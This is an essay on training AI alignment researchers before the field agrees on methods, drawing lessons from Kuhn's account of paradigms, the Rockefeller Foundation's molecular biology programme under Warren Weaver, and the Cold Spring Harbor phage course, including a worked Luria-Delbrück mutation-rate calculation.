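# What molecular biology, computer science and cognitive science suggest about training AI alignment researchers

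## Training researchers before a field agrees on its methods

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Researchers still disagree about which problems matter most, which methods could solve them and what evidence would show that a method works, but they already train newcomers through doctorates and fellowships. A fellowship funds a fixed term of research or training, usually under a mentor, and usually doesn't lead to a degree.

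Disagreement over methods makes teaching hard. A physics lecturer can ask a student how fast a ball rolls down an inclined plane, and because physicists agree on the answer and on how to reach it, the student learns within minutes whether the method was right. An alignment mentor might ask how to check the honesty of an AI system that is more capable than the people examining it. There is no agreed answer to check the student's work against, and a second mentor might think it the wrong question to start from.

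### How students learn from model solutions

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, gave the best-known account of what the physics lecturer has and the alignment mentor lacks. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he called it a paradigm, meaning the shared problems, methods and model solutions that a mature science teaches its students. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the model solutions, or exemplars, are the core of the idea. An exemplar is a concrete achievement that later scientists admire and work from, such as Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry. They find new puzzles in it, use its techniques to solve them, and judge each new solution by comparing it with the exemplar.

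Students meet exemplars mostly as homework. In a 1970 postscript to the book, quoted on the wiki Art and Popular Culture, Kuhn gave the inclined plane, the conical pendulum and Keplerian orbits as problems that all physicists begin with. Someone who has worked through enough of them starts to see an unfamiliar problem as a version of a familiar one. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as reasoning by analogy rather than following an almost mechanical procedure. Students in one discipline also use much the same textbooks, as the blogger koganbot points out in *Kuhn 9*, so they learn much the same models. That helps explain how two physicists who have never met can agree that a paper is good.

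This kind of training produces loyalty as well as skill. Kuhn thought that ordinary puzzle-solving, or "normal science", progresses only when scientists commit strongly to shared theories, instruments and techniques, and that instilling this commitment is a key part of training. In a mature science, the benefits of this commitment usually outweigh the drawbacks, since most of the puzzles can be solved within the tradition. In a young field, the same kind of training could tie students to a mentor's framework before anyone has shown that the framework works.

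Kuhn's account suggests that a field without exemplars is unlikely to succeed by writing down the rules of good research and teaching those. Scientists judge a solution by its similarity to solutions they already accept, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to seeing a likeness between two members of a family, which nobody does by applying rules. Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, contrasts this with grammar drills. A student who learns to conjugate from one model verb could have learned from another verb, or from the rule itself, so the example is dispensable. Scientists have no such rule for extending their models to new cases.

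Kuhn named five qualities that scientists want in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. A student could memorise the list and still not know which of two theories is simpler, or whether simplicity should outweigh accuracy when they conflict.

Much of what a researcher knows is therefore tacit knowledge, skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by working beside someone who has it. Every science depends on it, but in a mature science students also learn what counts as good work from textbook exercises with known answers. Where there are no such exercises, they have to learn it from a person, by seeing which experiments a mentor abandons, which results the mentor distrusts, and what happens to their own drafts. Students probably acquire research taste, the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, largely in this way. Kuhn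 was writing about mature sciences, so applying his ideas to new fields is an inference. Without an accepted exemplar to compare against, neither mentor nor student can easily tell good taste from habit.

### Whether alignment is pre-paradigmatic

Kuhn thought that before a science has its first paradigm, competing schools disagree about theories, procedures and even what sorts of things exist, and spend much of their energy arguing about these fundamentals. In his account, this period ends when one school solves the problems they share so impressively that members of the other schools join it.

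Alignment researchers often describe their field as pre-paradigmatic. Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the theory of what goal-directed systems are and how they behave), defines the term in its wiki page *Pre-paradigmatic* as the absence of an agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. The page adds that researchers do broadly agree on a cluster of problems.

Adam Shimi's survey of the field, *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), bears this out. Shimi, then a researcher at the alignment company Conjecture, reviewed the work of several theorists. One was bringing results from neuroscience into alignment, another was proving theorems about when AI systems would tend to seek power, and a third was studying how competitive pressure might lead to disaster. Shimi found something useful in each approach and would not have bet on any of them. Yet these researchers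 all understood the same basic problems, such as the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to favour the same dangerous steps.

All of this fits Kuhn's description well, including the agreement about problems. His rival schools also share problems but lack a solution that everyone accepts. So the label seems right for the theoretical work that Shimi surveyed. It is less clearly right where researchers experiment on existing models. A mentor in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can plant a behaviour in a small model and ask a student to find it. The mentor knows the answer, so the exercise works much like a textbook problem. It is harder to know whether a student who does it well could also find an unplanted behaviour in a much larger model.

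In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, Shimi (2022) also compares alignment to archaeology, geology and evolutionary biology. People who study heat or fluids can probe them directly. Archaeologists often cannot do this with their subject because it is in the past, and alignment researchers cannot because the very powerful systems that worry them do not exist yet. Readers can easily mistake this comparison for a denial that alignment is pre-paradigmatic.

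Shimi's comparison of alignment with archaeology concerns access to the object of study, which a field can lack while still agreeing on its methods. Archaeologists, unlike alignment researchers, know how to go about their work. Their teachers can show a student how to read the layers in a trench, and other archaeologists will mostly accept the reading. So lack of access cannot be the whole reason alignment has so few textbook problems. Alignment researchers also lack agreed ways of arguing from the systems they can observe to the ones they cannot.

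The parallel is limited because researchers can study the remains of past events, but for future AI systems they have only precursors. Shimi also thought that alignment researchers could not rely on trial and error, since there might be no second try after building a powerful system with the wrong aim. Shimi lists other ordinary scientific assumptions that may fail, including that a researcher can study a system in isolation and that its present behaviour is a fair guide to its future behaviour. Each of these difficulties has a precedent in some other field, but Shimi considers the combination unique to alignment. Since the essay appeared in June 2022, researchers have gained far more capable systems to experiment on. This has eased the problem of access but not removed it, because the worry extends to systems more capable than any that researchers can yet test.

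For newcomers, the dispute is about how much of the existing work to read. The writer Alexey Guzey gave the most radical advice in *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* (2023): "discard history, stop reading the literature, and think for yourself". Guzey thought most past work on alignment was probably irrelevant, as most alchemy was to chemists. He suggested that newcomers set a timer for an hour and write down everything they think about alignment, repeat this on later days until they run out of things to write, and only then read other people's work. His main evidence that the field was changing was a paper by Collin Burns and colleagues, which found a way to learn something about what a language model "believes" without human labels, but he admitted he didn't know whether the change was really under way.

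If early reading gives students commitments as well as knowledge, waiting to read may protect ideas they would otherwise drop. But the result that changed Guzey's own mind was in the literature, and a newcomer who had stopped reading would have missed it.

The history in Shimi's *Productive Mistakes* also counts against discarding past work. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy at first predicted observations less accurately than Ptolemy's, and chemists worked out basic molecular formulas by combining several approaches that were each partly right. Such progress needs variety among researchers, which favours thinking alone for a while, but it also needs researchers who know one another's failures well enough to build on them. Writing first and reading the literature afterwards seems a reasonable compromise.

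Neither writer had much evidence about trainees, though Shimi ran a small programme called Refine, which aimed to produce researchers with new approaches. A few weeks after the first cohort finished, Conjecture wrote in *What I Learned Running Refine* that it planned no further cohort, partly because fully meeting the programme's aim would have taken more effort. A single cohort is too little evidence to settle whether the idea was sound.

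### How a specialty grows, and what changes for its students

Kuhn's account helps to explain why agreement matters for training, but it explains less about how a few scattered people become a community that can train others. In *The development of a scientific specialty*, the sociologist Nicholas Mullins (1972) proposed a four-stage sequence based on the phage group, a circle of biologists and physicists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. Lee Harvey (2012) describes and criticises the model at length in *Social Research Glossary*, and the table below follows that description.

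| Stage | How researchers work | What happens to students |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered individuals | A few scientists come to see a problem in a similar way, sometimes without knowing of one another. Most have other commitments. | No groups of students form. |
| Network | Pairs and trios talk regularly, work together and recruit colleagues. Successful networks agree on a programme of research. | Members begin to take on students. |
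| Cluster | Three or more researchers with doctorates reinforce one another's interests at one or a few institutions. The group acquires a name and a culture. | Graduate students gather around the leading figures. Their outside contacts narrow to people with similar interests. |
| Specialty | Successful students carry the work to other institutions. | Institutions recruit and train people for recognised posts in the specialty. |

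Mullins called the first stage "normal", which is confusing because it is much more like Kuhn's pre-paradigm period than Kuhn's normal science. Scientists leave this stage when they form a network around a promising piece of work, but the network develops no further without a research breakthrough. Later growth requires a research programme, a place to train students, someone to organise the group, and money. Mullins thought most groups never affect the course of science.

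The step from cluster to specialty matters most for training. A cluster can be lively and publish a great deal, but it still relies on personal contacts, its members come and go quickly, and a student's chances depend on knowing the right people. A specialty has a regular way of bringing in strangers, though its members lose some of the community spirit they had when the group was small.

Harvey is sceptical of the whole scheme, with reason. Observers identified and named the phage group only in retrospect, so Mullins already knew the outcome when deciding who belonged to it. Mullins later applied the stages to American sociology, where they fit less well. Mullins linked the Chicago school's failure to recruit many graduate students in the 1930s to the death of the philosopher George Herbert Mead, but left out the Depression and the 1934 retirement of Robert Park, another leading figure at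 Chicago. The stages are best taken as a description of what growth can look like. They give a funder no good reason to expect that one more fellowship will turn a network into a cluster.

### Four tests of durable research capacity

Durable research capacity is a field's ability to keep producing original research and new supervisors after its founders and first funders have left. Counts of papers, students or grants measure it poorly because they can all rise while a founder is energetic and a funder is generous, and then collapse. Four tests measure it better.

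1. Trainees become independent researchers and supervisors. It is not enough that they find jobs in the field. Some of them have to choose their own problems, and then train students who can do the same.

2. Institutions outlive their founders and first funder. A laboratory, department or course passes if it keeps working under new leaders and on other people's money. Survival in name alone does not count.

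3. Others can reproduce the methods. Tacit knowledge is the obstacle here, because a technique that works only for people who learned it in one laboratory may disappear with that laboratory. Courses and shared tools help to spread it. So does a model system, a simple organism, machine or task that many researchers agree to study so that they can compare results.

4. Training changes when the problems change. Teachers who have committed themselves to a tradition can go on passing it down long after the interesting questions have moved elsewhere.

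A field can pass one of these tests and fail another, sometimes for the same reason. Permanent posts help a department outlive its founders, but they also let its professors teach the same material for thirty years. The fourth test matters especially for alignment because the systems its researchers study change so quickly. The other three take a long time to apply, since it may take decades to see whether a supervisor's students have produced good supervisors of their own.

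Molecular biology, computer science and cognitive science are useful comparisons because each began training researchers while its members still disagreed about problems and methods, and enough time has passed to see what lasted. Their successes are easier to find than their failures, because few people want to write the history of a course or centre that failed.

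## The Rockefeller Foundation's programme in molecular biology, 1933–1951

Molecular biologists explain living things by the molecules that make them up. The field got its name in 1938, and its most famous result, the double-helix structure of DNA, came in 1953. The Rockefeller Foundation, one of the largest American charities, began paying for such work in 1933. The discipline did not yet exist and nobody taught courses in it, so the foundation's officers looked for physicists and chemists and paid them to work on biological problems.

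Warren Weaver, who ran the programme, was a mathematician. *Warren Weaver* (Rees, 1987) describes him as a Wisconsin professor who had written a textbook on electromagnetism with the physicist Max Mason and had concluded that he lacked the "creative spark" of a good researcher. Mason, by then the foundation's president, invited him to New York in 1931. Weaver told the trustees that the most striking progress in science would soon come in biology, and that he was the wrong person to lead the work because he had no training in it, but they hired him anyway. He had roughly $2 million a year to spend, a large share of the money then available for research in the United States.

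Weaver contributed a way of finding people and paying them, year after year, to pursue one aim. His idea was not new. As the historian Robert Kohler points out in *The Management of Science* (1976), biologists had long hoped to apply physics and chemistry to life, and they knew how hard it was. Weaver was not an especially good forecaster either, since he had thought interest in quantum mechanics would not last.

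### How Weaver found and funded people

In the 1920s the Rockefeller charities mostly paid for buildings and endowments. One of them, the General Education Board, spent $12.2 million on natural science in the United States. According to Kohler, it set aside 1.1 per cent of this for research, and 98 per cent went to nine institutions. The trustees liked such gifts partly because nobody could accuse them of telling scientists what to study.

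Weaver's method required much closer contact with scientists. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's own account, he worked with three full-time officers, who in three years made 531 visits to 312 laboratories in the United States and 17 European countries. They looked for physicists and chemists whose work might help biology and tried to win them over one at a time. They also recorded what they saw in notebooks, so Weaver could compare laboratories whose staff knew little of one another.

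Weaver mainly gave project grants. They averaged about $6,700 a year, usually lasted three years, and went to one scientist or to a small group that often crossed disciplines. The university paid the overheads. By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 projects, 31 of them in the United States. In Copenhagen, Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh received money to use radioactive isotopes in physiology. In Uppsala, The Svedberg received money to develop the ultracentrifuge for use in biochemistry. The machine spins solutions fast enough to separate large molecules.

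Kohler shows that Weaver came to this tool partly by accident. He first hoped to rely on grants to institutions, but the trustees suspended those when the foundation's income fell in the Depression. His original plan was also much broader. Mason cut psychology and most of the physical sciences from it before it reached the trustees, and in 1934 the trustees dropped the earth sciences, which left the physics and chemistry of "vital processes". The foundation made larger grants again as the economy recovered. Its *Confidential Monthly Report* (January 1949) listed $1,240,865 for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech).

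The early programme also depended on promises that had little to do with molecules. In 1934 Weaver asked the trustees whether science could learn to breed "superior men", bring sex under rational control and "rationalize human behavior". He presented his grants together with the medical division's work on psychiatry, under the name "psychobiology". Kohler thinks this association probably secured Weaver's later freedom to fund basic research. In 1937 the foundation moved hormones and sex research to the medical division, and Weaver turned further towards chemistry. The name "molecular biology" appeared in the annual report a year later.

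Several scientists objected when the trustees reviewed the programme in 1934. Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, said that physical and chemical methods were general tools, not a new programme. He also feared that scientists would choose topics for the money, and thought it odd for mathematicians and physicists to have so much influence over biology. David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, was friendlier but expected decades of slow accumulation before any important problem was solved. Raymond Fosdick, the trustee who led the review, kept the programme and asked for stricter selection.

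Flexner's worry about money applies to any young field with one dominant funder. Weaver conceded in 1936 that much of the support had increased the quantity of research without changing its nature or quality. He defended the programme by pointing to a smaller group of projects, including those of Bohr's circle and the chemist Linus Pauling at Caltech, that he believed would not otherwise have happened.

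### Max Delbrück's move from physics to biology

The foundation also paid for fellowships, one of which brought the German physicist Max Delbrück into biology. His first fellowship, in 1931, was for physics in Copenhagen and Zurich. Physicists had found that some measurements rule each other out, and in Copenhagen Niels Bohr was asking whether the same might be true in biology. He thought a biologist might not be able to track all of an organism's molecules and also observe it as a living thing.

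Delbrück told a Caltech interviewer that he found Bohr's idea both fascinating and annoyingly vague, and that it made him want to learn some biology. He turned down a job with the physicist Wolfgang Pauli and took one in Berlin, near the biology institutes. He said he no longer remembered his actual motive for this choice, only what he had later said about it. Bohr's prediction turned out to be wrong, but Delbrück took the problem it raised seriously for years.

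Delbrück's job in Berlin was to advise the experimental physicist Lise Meitner on theory. He recalled in *How It Was* (1980) that he did biology on the side, in a private seminar that met mostly at his mother's house. He wrote a long paper with the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and the radiation specialist K. G. Zimmer on how radiation causes mutations, in which they described genes as fairly stable large molecules. His university career stalled because the Nazi authorities, who required would-be lecturers to attend an indoctrination camp, still thought him politically immature after two sessions.

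In 1937 an officer from the foundation's Paris office called to see what its former fellows were doing and suggested that Delbrück study population genetics in London. Delbrück asked for Caltech instead, and to his surprise the officer agreed at once. The foundation mainly required that his job in Berlin stay open for him. He did not have to win a competition or write a detailed research plan, because the foundation already knew him and had kept in touch.

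Delbrück had come to Caltech to work on fruit flies, the organism that had made its geneticists famous, but he found almost immediately that he could not follow their papers, in which "every genotype was about a mile long". Then he heard about Emory Ellis, who worked in the same building and had taught himself to grow bacterial viruses, or phages, starting from a litre of Los Angeles sewage. When Ellis spread phages over a layer of bacteria, each particle left a hole about a millimetre wide by the next morning, and the holes were easy to count. For a physicist this was close to doing experiments on single atoms, so Delbrück gave up flies and joined him.

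Ellis left phage research after a year, apparently because his fellowship required him to study cancer. Delbrück's fellowship had no such restriction, and the foundation renewed it. Two people are too few to prove a rule, and Ellis may have had other reasons, but the contrast suggests how much a narrow condition can hold back research when nobody yet knows which organism or problem will be productive to study.

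The second year ended after war had begun in Europe, and Delbrück could not easily return to Berlin. Caltech offered him nothing, and he lived for several months on money from friends. The foundation then told him of a physics post at Vanderbilt University in Nashville and paid half of the $2,500 salary, on the understanding that he could spend half his time on research. At Vanderbilt he began to work with Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey, and from 1945 he helped to teach phage methods at Cold Spring Harbor. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), Caltech offered him a chair of biology in December 1946.

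It therefore took Delbrück more than nine years from the 1937 fellowship, which paid for two of them, to get an established post in his new field. Without the half-salary he might well have gone back to teaching physics full time. He wrote to Weaver in 1967 that without the foundation he would "hardly have been able to make my contributions to biology". A grateful letter to a patron is weak evidence by itself, but the record of jobs and payments supports his claim.

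His case also shows how hard it is to separate the programme's effects from those of politics. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* (Rheinberger, 2012) lists many founders of the field who emigrated, by force or by choice, including Luria, who had a Guggenheim fellowship, and Max Perutz, who went from Vienna to Cambridge. The Rockefeller Foundation helped many refugees to settle, but it did not cause them to leave. In a politically calmer decade, more of them might have taken a fellowship for a year and gone home.

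### The planned exit

By the 1950s governments and industry were paying for molecular biology on a larger scale than the foundation could. The Rockefeller Archive Center, which holds the foundation's records, dates the end of the programme to 1951 and credits Weaver with planning the exit. He urged the trustees to move into agriculture, where plant breeders could use what biologists had learned.

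The foundation seems to have tapered its spending rather than stopped it. Weaver later put the total for experimental biology at roughly $90 million between 1932 and his retirement in 1959, and the foundation was still supplying equipment to the Pasteur Institute in Paris in the mid-1950s. Other funders also wanted to enter the field he was leaving. His exit is a good precedent for handing a field over to other funders, but it gives little guidance on leaving one that has only a single funder.

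### The Nobel figures

Admirers of the programme often point out that, of 18 Nobel laureates between 1954 and 1965 who had worked on some aspect of molecular biology, 15 had received the foundation's help, on average more than 19 years before the prize. Rees traces the figures to Weaver's autobiography, *Scene of Change* (1970), in which Weaver credits the list of laureates to the geneticist George Beadle. Neither man was disinterested, since Weaver was looking for objective support for his view of his own programme and Beadle had won a Nobel Prize in 1958 after years of foundation funding.

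The long interval between grant and prize rules out the possibility that the foundation simply funded people who were already Nobel laureates, but it is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. The programme began in the early 1930s and the prizes on the list came from 1954 onwards, so any laureate on the list who received a grant in the first decade would have waited a long time for the prize, however the officers chose grant recipients.

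The figure of 15 out of 18 is an example of selection on success, the error of inferring causes from cases chosen because they succeeded. To judge how well Weaver chose scientists, one would need to know how many of those he supported achieved little, and how similar scientists fared without his help. Private foundations were the most important patrons of American academic science before the war, so many eminent biologists would have received Rockefeller money even if its officers had chosen no better than anyone else. "Help" could also mean anything from a fellowship that changed someone's field to a grant for equipment.

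The count also depends on how one defines molecular biology. In a letter to Francis Crick, Weaver (1965) defined it as the use of the techniques of the physical sciences on basic biological problems at the molecular level or below, which closely matches what he had funded. He was objecting to narrower definitions, including one centred on the molecular basis of heredity, which might have produced a different list. The list also leaves out Delbrück, perhaps the best example of what a fellowship could do, because he did not win his prize until 1969.

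### Whether the programme created a discipline

Historians have argued over how much credit Weaver deserves for molecular biology. Kohler calls him a "manager of science", who set priorities for a whole area, looked for its weak points and found people to work on them, but did not supervise their experiments. On this account Weaver owed much to the foundation's structure and to Fosdick, who protected him from nervous trustees. The choice of biology was partly luck, because Weaver's predecessor, the plant physiologist Herman Spoehr, had wanted to develop the sciences behind agriculture and forestry but resigned in 1931 after less than a year.

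Pnina Abir-Am challenged the standard view in 1982. According to García Deister's summary in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011), Abir-Am granted that the foundation was one of the steadiest sources of money while biology was becoming molecular, but argued that this doesn't show it produced the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. In her view, the foundation's policy carried techniques from physics into biology, a process she called colonisation. This sped up the use of molecular methods without giving biologists a new discipline.

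Four historians, John Fuerst, Ditta Bartels, Robert Olby and Edward Yoxen, published replies in 1984. Fuerst and Yoxen thought that the transfer to biology had involved more than technique. Fuerst thought physics also helped to define which problems molecular biologists would study. Yoxen thought the foundation chose problems and experimental systems, and changed what biologists would accept as an explanation. Abir-Am answered that they had mistaken the foundation's philosophy for its practice. Its officers may have believed that physics would explain life, but they paid for the transfer of tools.

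García Deister supports Abir-Am with the history of gene regulation, or how cells switch genes on and off. In the 1950s François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked on different floors of the Pasteur Institute, one on viruses that lie dormant in bacteria and the other on how bacteria come to make an enzyme. Gene regulation became a problem they could state only when they noticed that their results looked alike. It was not among the great problems of biology that Pauling set out for the foundation in 1945, and no funder could have assigned it to a trainee in advance.

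Abir-Am has the better case that the programme did not found a discipline, and Kohler's evidence supports her. He writes that Weaver aimed to change biology, not to develop disciplines. Spreading techniques, however, meant training people as well as supplying equipment, because much of the knowledge was tacit. Rheinberger points out that in the 1930s and 1940s only a few laboratories had the new instruments and knew how to run them, so scientists had to travel. The programme could therefore do a great deal for the field's ability to train researchers without founding a discipline.

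### What lasted

The programme was most successful at producing independent researchers. Kohler finds that by the late 1930s there was a new generation of biochemists, many from Weaver's programme, who could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge and also understood physiology. Delbrück went further, choosing his own problem and then training others to work on it. A fair success rate would also have to include the fellows who went back to physics or gave up research, who are much harder to find in the histories.

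The programme did much less to build institutions that could outlive it. In 1938 Weaver described biophysics as "still for the most part an orphan subject", which able young physicists avoided because they saw little chance of a permanent job. He knew the remedy would be professorships, laboratories, and regular recruitment and training, but the foundation was unwilling to take that on. Molecular biology survived the end of the programme because universities and governments created posts, including those at the Cambridge laboratory where Perutz worked.

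The methods spread slowly beyond the places where they were invented. Rheinberger dates the wide use of the main instruments to the late 1950s, when scientists could run them without knowing how to build them. Before then, a laboratory that wanted a method usually had to send someone to learn it or hire someone who already knew it.

Weaver readily dropped topics to adapt to new problems, and his officers let fellows do the same. This was easier for him than for a university department because he had no syllabus to revise, had few permanent staff to retrain, and left others to decide what the next generation of students should learn.

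## The phage course at Cold Spring Harbor, 1945–1970

Cold Spring Harbor, a small laboratory on the north shore of Long Island, offered a quicker way to spread research skills than visits between laboratories. Every summer from 1945 to 1970, a few experienced scientists taught a small class to experiment on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, then sent the students home to use what they had learned. Max Delbrück, the physicist who had moved into biology on a Rockefeller fellowship, organised the first course.

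### Seven viruses and one bacterium

A bacteriophage, or phage, attaches to a bacterium and multiplies inside it, and about half an hour later some 200 new particles come out. Delbrück's circle wanted to know what happened in that half hour. They also hoped to learn from the answer what a gene is, because the new particles inherit the properties of the old one.

Phages had practical advantages too. The holes they leave in a layer of bacteria can be counted the next day, whereas a geneticist who crosses fruit flies waits about ten days for the next generation. *Nearly a century of discoveries in bacterial genetics* also stresses that bacteria grow in populations so large that even very rare mutations turn up often enough to measure.

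Few people had made good use of these advantages. Thomas Anderson, an electron microscopist who worked with the group, remembered Delbrück's first phage papers as a "little green island of logic in the mud-flat of conflicting reports", according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993).

Part of the trouble was that until 1944 most researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, as the National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993) explains. Two laboratories could therefore both get correct results that were not comparable. If one found that its phage released 200 particles from each bacterium and another found 80, the difference might lie in the viruses, the bacteria or somebody's technique, and neither laboratory could tell which without borrowing the other's materials.

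In 1944 Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, all of which infect strain B of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They called this agreement the phage treaty. It gave them a model system, so two laboratories that disagreed about T4 could repeat each other's experiments and find out who was right. It probably also made the course more useful, since students who learned on these phages could go home and compare their results with everyone else's.

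### Three weeks at the bench

Delbrück was the main teacher of the first three courses. He could hold them at Cold Spring Harbor because its director, Milislav Demerec, had switched from studying fruit flies to studying bacteria and phages and wanted others to do the same. Applicants had to pass a test. The first course required "facility in the processes of multiplication and division of large numbers", some calculus, and knowledge of exponential functions.

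Students needed the arithmetic to count phages. A millilitre of fluid may contain more than a billion, but a person can count only a few hundred holes on a plate. A student dilutes the fluid a hundredfold three times in a row, then spreads a tenth of a millilitre of the result on a plate. If there are 150 holes the next morning, the original fluid had 150 × 10 × 1,000,000, or 1.5 billion, phages per millilitre. A student who loses track of one dilution gets an answer wrong by a factor of a hundred.

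Delbrück planned the course for biochemists and physicists as well as biologists. Its students ranged from recent PhDs to Leo Szilard, a well-known nuclear physicist who took it in 1947. Until 1953, recruits to phage research came in roughly equal numbers from the physical and biological sciences, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Return to Caltech* (1993).

University departments found it hard to retrain people in this way because their curricula were fixed, and a biochemist who needed genetics could not easily enrol as an undergraduate again. The Physiology Course at Woods Hole in Massachusetts met a similar need. In *One must reconstitute the functions of interest from purified proteins*, a former student recalls that in 1962 and 1963 the course's director brought together teachers from biochemistry, physics, genetics and cell biology, a mixture that was then uncommon even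 in a whole department.

The fullest records of the phage course come from its last years. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Annual Report 1968* (1968) describes a three-week course, held from 11 July to 1 August and led by Harrison Echols of Wisconsin and Ethan Signer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Most of the 20 students already had doctorates, and one came from Bell Telephone Laboratories. Alongside laboratory sessions and discussions, they heard 18 seminars, many from visitors working on the problems they described.

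Two years later William Dove, also of Wisconsin, and René Thomas of Brussels ran the course. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Annual Report 1970* (1970), they wanted students to become competent in the strategies of molecular genetics. Students learned to select mutants, use them to count the genes involved in a process, map those genes, and study how mutants reverted to normal. These are ways of approaching a problem as well as laboratory skills, and students could use them on organisms other than phage.

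Nearly everyone lived on site. James Watson, who became the laboratory's director in 1968, wrote that there was little to do except go to lectures, talk science, swim, sail and read in the library. He thought this was a great advantage. Students could question the visiting speakers closely, and conversations that got muddled late in the evening could resume at breakfast.

Gordon Lark took the course in 1949, at 18, on Szilard's advice. He could not afford the fees, so Mark Adams, who had taken over the teaching, hired him as a summer technician, and Lark washed dishes to pay his way. In an interview, Lark (2015) called Adams "the best teacher I had ever met". Adams would not let Lark begin research until he had taken the course. He also paired Lark, by far the youngest in the class, with an older student, Joe Bertani, which Lark remembered as a great kindness.

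Lark recalled that after the course he worked with Adams on the phage T5, and that the first of that work was published in 1950. He was still in the field in 1968, when the laboratory's annual symposium included a paper he co-wrote on bacterial DNA. His recollection is affectionate and, by his own account, hazy in places. But it shows that the course was only the start of his training, since he then had the rest of the summer to do research alongside the person who had taught him.

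### A calculation in the group's style

An experiment that Delbrück published with Luria in 1943 shows why the teachers cared so much about exponentials. When phages attack a culture of bacteria, most of the bacteria die, but a few resistant ones may survive and multiply. Contact with the phage might have made them resistant, or they might have descended from bacteria that had mutated by chance before exposure. Nobody could check directly, because the only way to find a resistant bacterium was to add phage.

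Luria realised that the two explanations predict different amounts of variation in the number of survivors. Suppose a researcher grows many separate cultures, each from a few bacteria, and adds phage to them. If contact causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of becoming resistant, and the number of survivors should vary from culture to culture only as much as chance sampling would produce. If mutation causes it, the number depends on when the mutation happened. A bacterium that mutates just before the phage arrives leaves one or two resistant cells, but one that mutates six divisions earlier leaves 64. Most cultures will then have few or no survivors, and an occasional culture will have a great many. Luria wrote to Delbrück with the idea, and two weeks later Delbrück supplied the mathematical theory.

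In an invented example, a student grows 20 cultures and adds phage to each. Eleven have no resistant bacteria, and the other nine have 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 21 and 64, for an average of five per culture. If contact with the phage caused resistance, most counts would be fairly close to five, and only about one culture in 150 would have none. Eleven out of 20 is far more than that, so the mutations must have come before the phage.

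The empty cultures also allow the student to estimate how often mutations occur. When events are rare and independent, the share of cultures in which none occurs is e^−m, where m is the mean number of events per culture. (This is the first term of the Poisson distribution.) Here:

e^−m = 11/20 = 0.55

m = −ln(0.55) ≈ 0.6 mutations per culture

If each culture contained 100 million bacteria, 0.6 mutations per culture is about six per billion bacteria. The estimate of 0.6 is a little higher than the fraction of cultures that contained resistant bacteria, nine in 20, because one or two of those cultures probably had more than one mutation. It is much lower than the average of five resistant bacteria per culture, because most of those bacteria descended from a few early mutants. A student who counted every resistant bacterium as a separate mutation would overestimate the rate about eightfold.

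Microbiologists still use this method. In *Complementary killing activities of Pbunavirus LS1 and Bruynoghevirus LUZ24 phages*, the researchers divided each bacterial culture among 90 small wells and added phage. They used the formula only if the phages had killed all the bacteria in 20 to 80 of the wells, presumably because a result near either extreme would depend on too few wells with surviving bacteria or too few without.

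Luria and Delbrück found the large variation expected if resistance arises by mutation. They were also lucky in their choice of bacteria. Greenspan and Kukan (2024) point out in *Historical Highlight* that biologists have since discovered other ways bacteria resist phages, and that a different strain of *E. coli* might have given results harder to interpret. Researchers who settle on a model system early can't know how much they owe to this kind of luck.

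### What became of the students

More than 400 people took the course over its 26 years. According to the National Academy of Sciences, at least 30 of the roughly 130 who attended in the first ten years became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. That is nearly one in four, which would be remarkable if a few weeks of teaching caused it. But there is no comparison with similar people who did not attend, and a physicist who gives up part of a summer to learn about phage has probably half decided to change fields already. The course may mainly have helped people act on an interest they already had.

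The figure also leaves out students who took the methods into other subjects. Judging by the programmes in the annual reports, five of the 20 students from 1968 had papers at the laboratory's symposium within the next two years. Only one of these papers, by Oscar Grau and two colleagues, had a phage in its title. The others were about how cells make RNA and how bacteria make an antibiotic. These students might well have had papers there without taking the course, but their work suggests that counting phage specialists understates how widely the training spread.

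Watson made the largest claim for the course, writing in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Annual Report 1969* that many leading figures in molecular biology had taken it. He thought its influence was perhaps comparable to that of the courses at the Bauhaus, the German school of design. He ran the laboratory and was trying to raise money for its buildings, so he had reason to praise the course generously.

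Delbrück's later career offers a rough comparison. In the early 1950s he turned from genes to perception and chose to study *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows towards light. According to the National Academy of Sciences, from 1965 he organised eight summer workshops on it at Cold Spring Harbor, which lasted about two months each and drew more than 100 people in all. But *Phycomyces* never became as important to the study of perception as phage was to the study of genes. The teacher and the place were the same, and the students had more time, so Delbrück's gifts and the summer format cannot fully explain the phage course's success. The phage course also had an organism that suited the questions people were asking.

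A few weeks seem to be enough to learn a technique. When the laboratory started a neurobiology programme in 1971, Watson reported that bright beginners quickly learned to record from nerve cells with fine electrodes. He believed that summer students also "learned what was important to do", which is closer to research taste. The seminars and meals with working scientists could have helped to teach this, but students had little chance in three weeks to choose a problem of their own, fail at it and choose a better one. They needed somewhere to do that after the course.

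### The phage meetings

The annual phage meetings gave former students a way to stay in touch. Delbrück held the first in Nashville in 1947, and eight people came. The group met at Cold Spring Harbor every year from the fourth meeting, in 1950, until 1981. Someone whose department had no other phage researchers could return each summer to hear unpublished results and find out which problems others had solved or given up.

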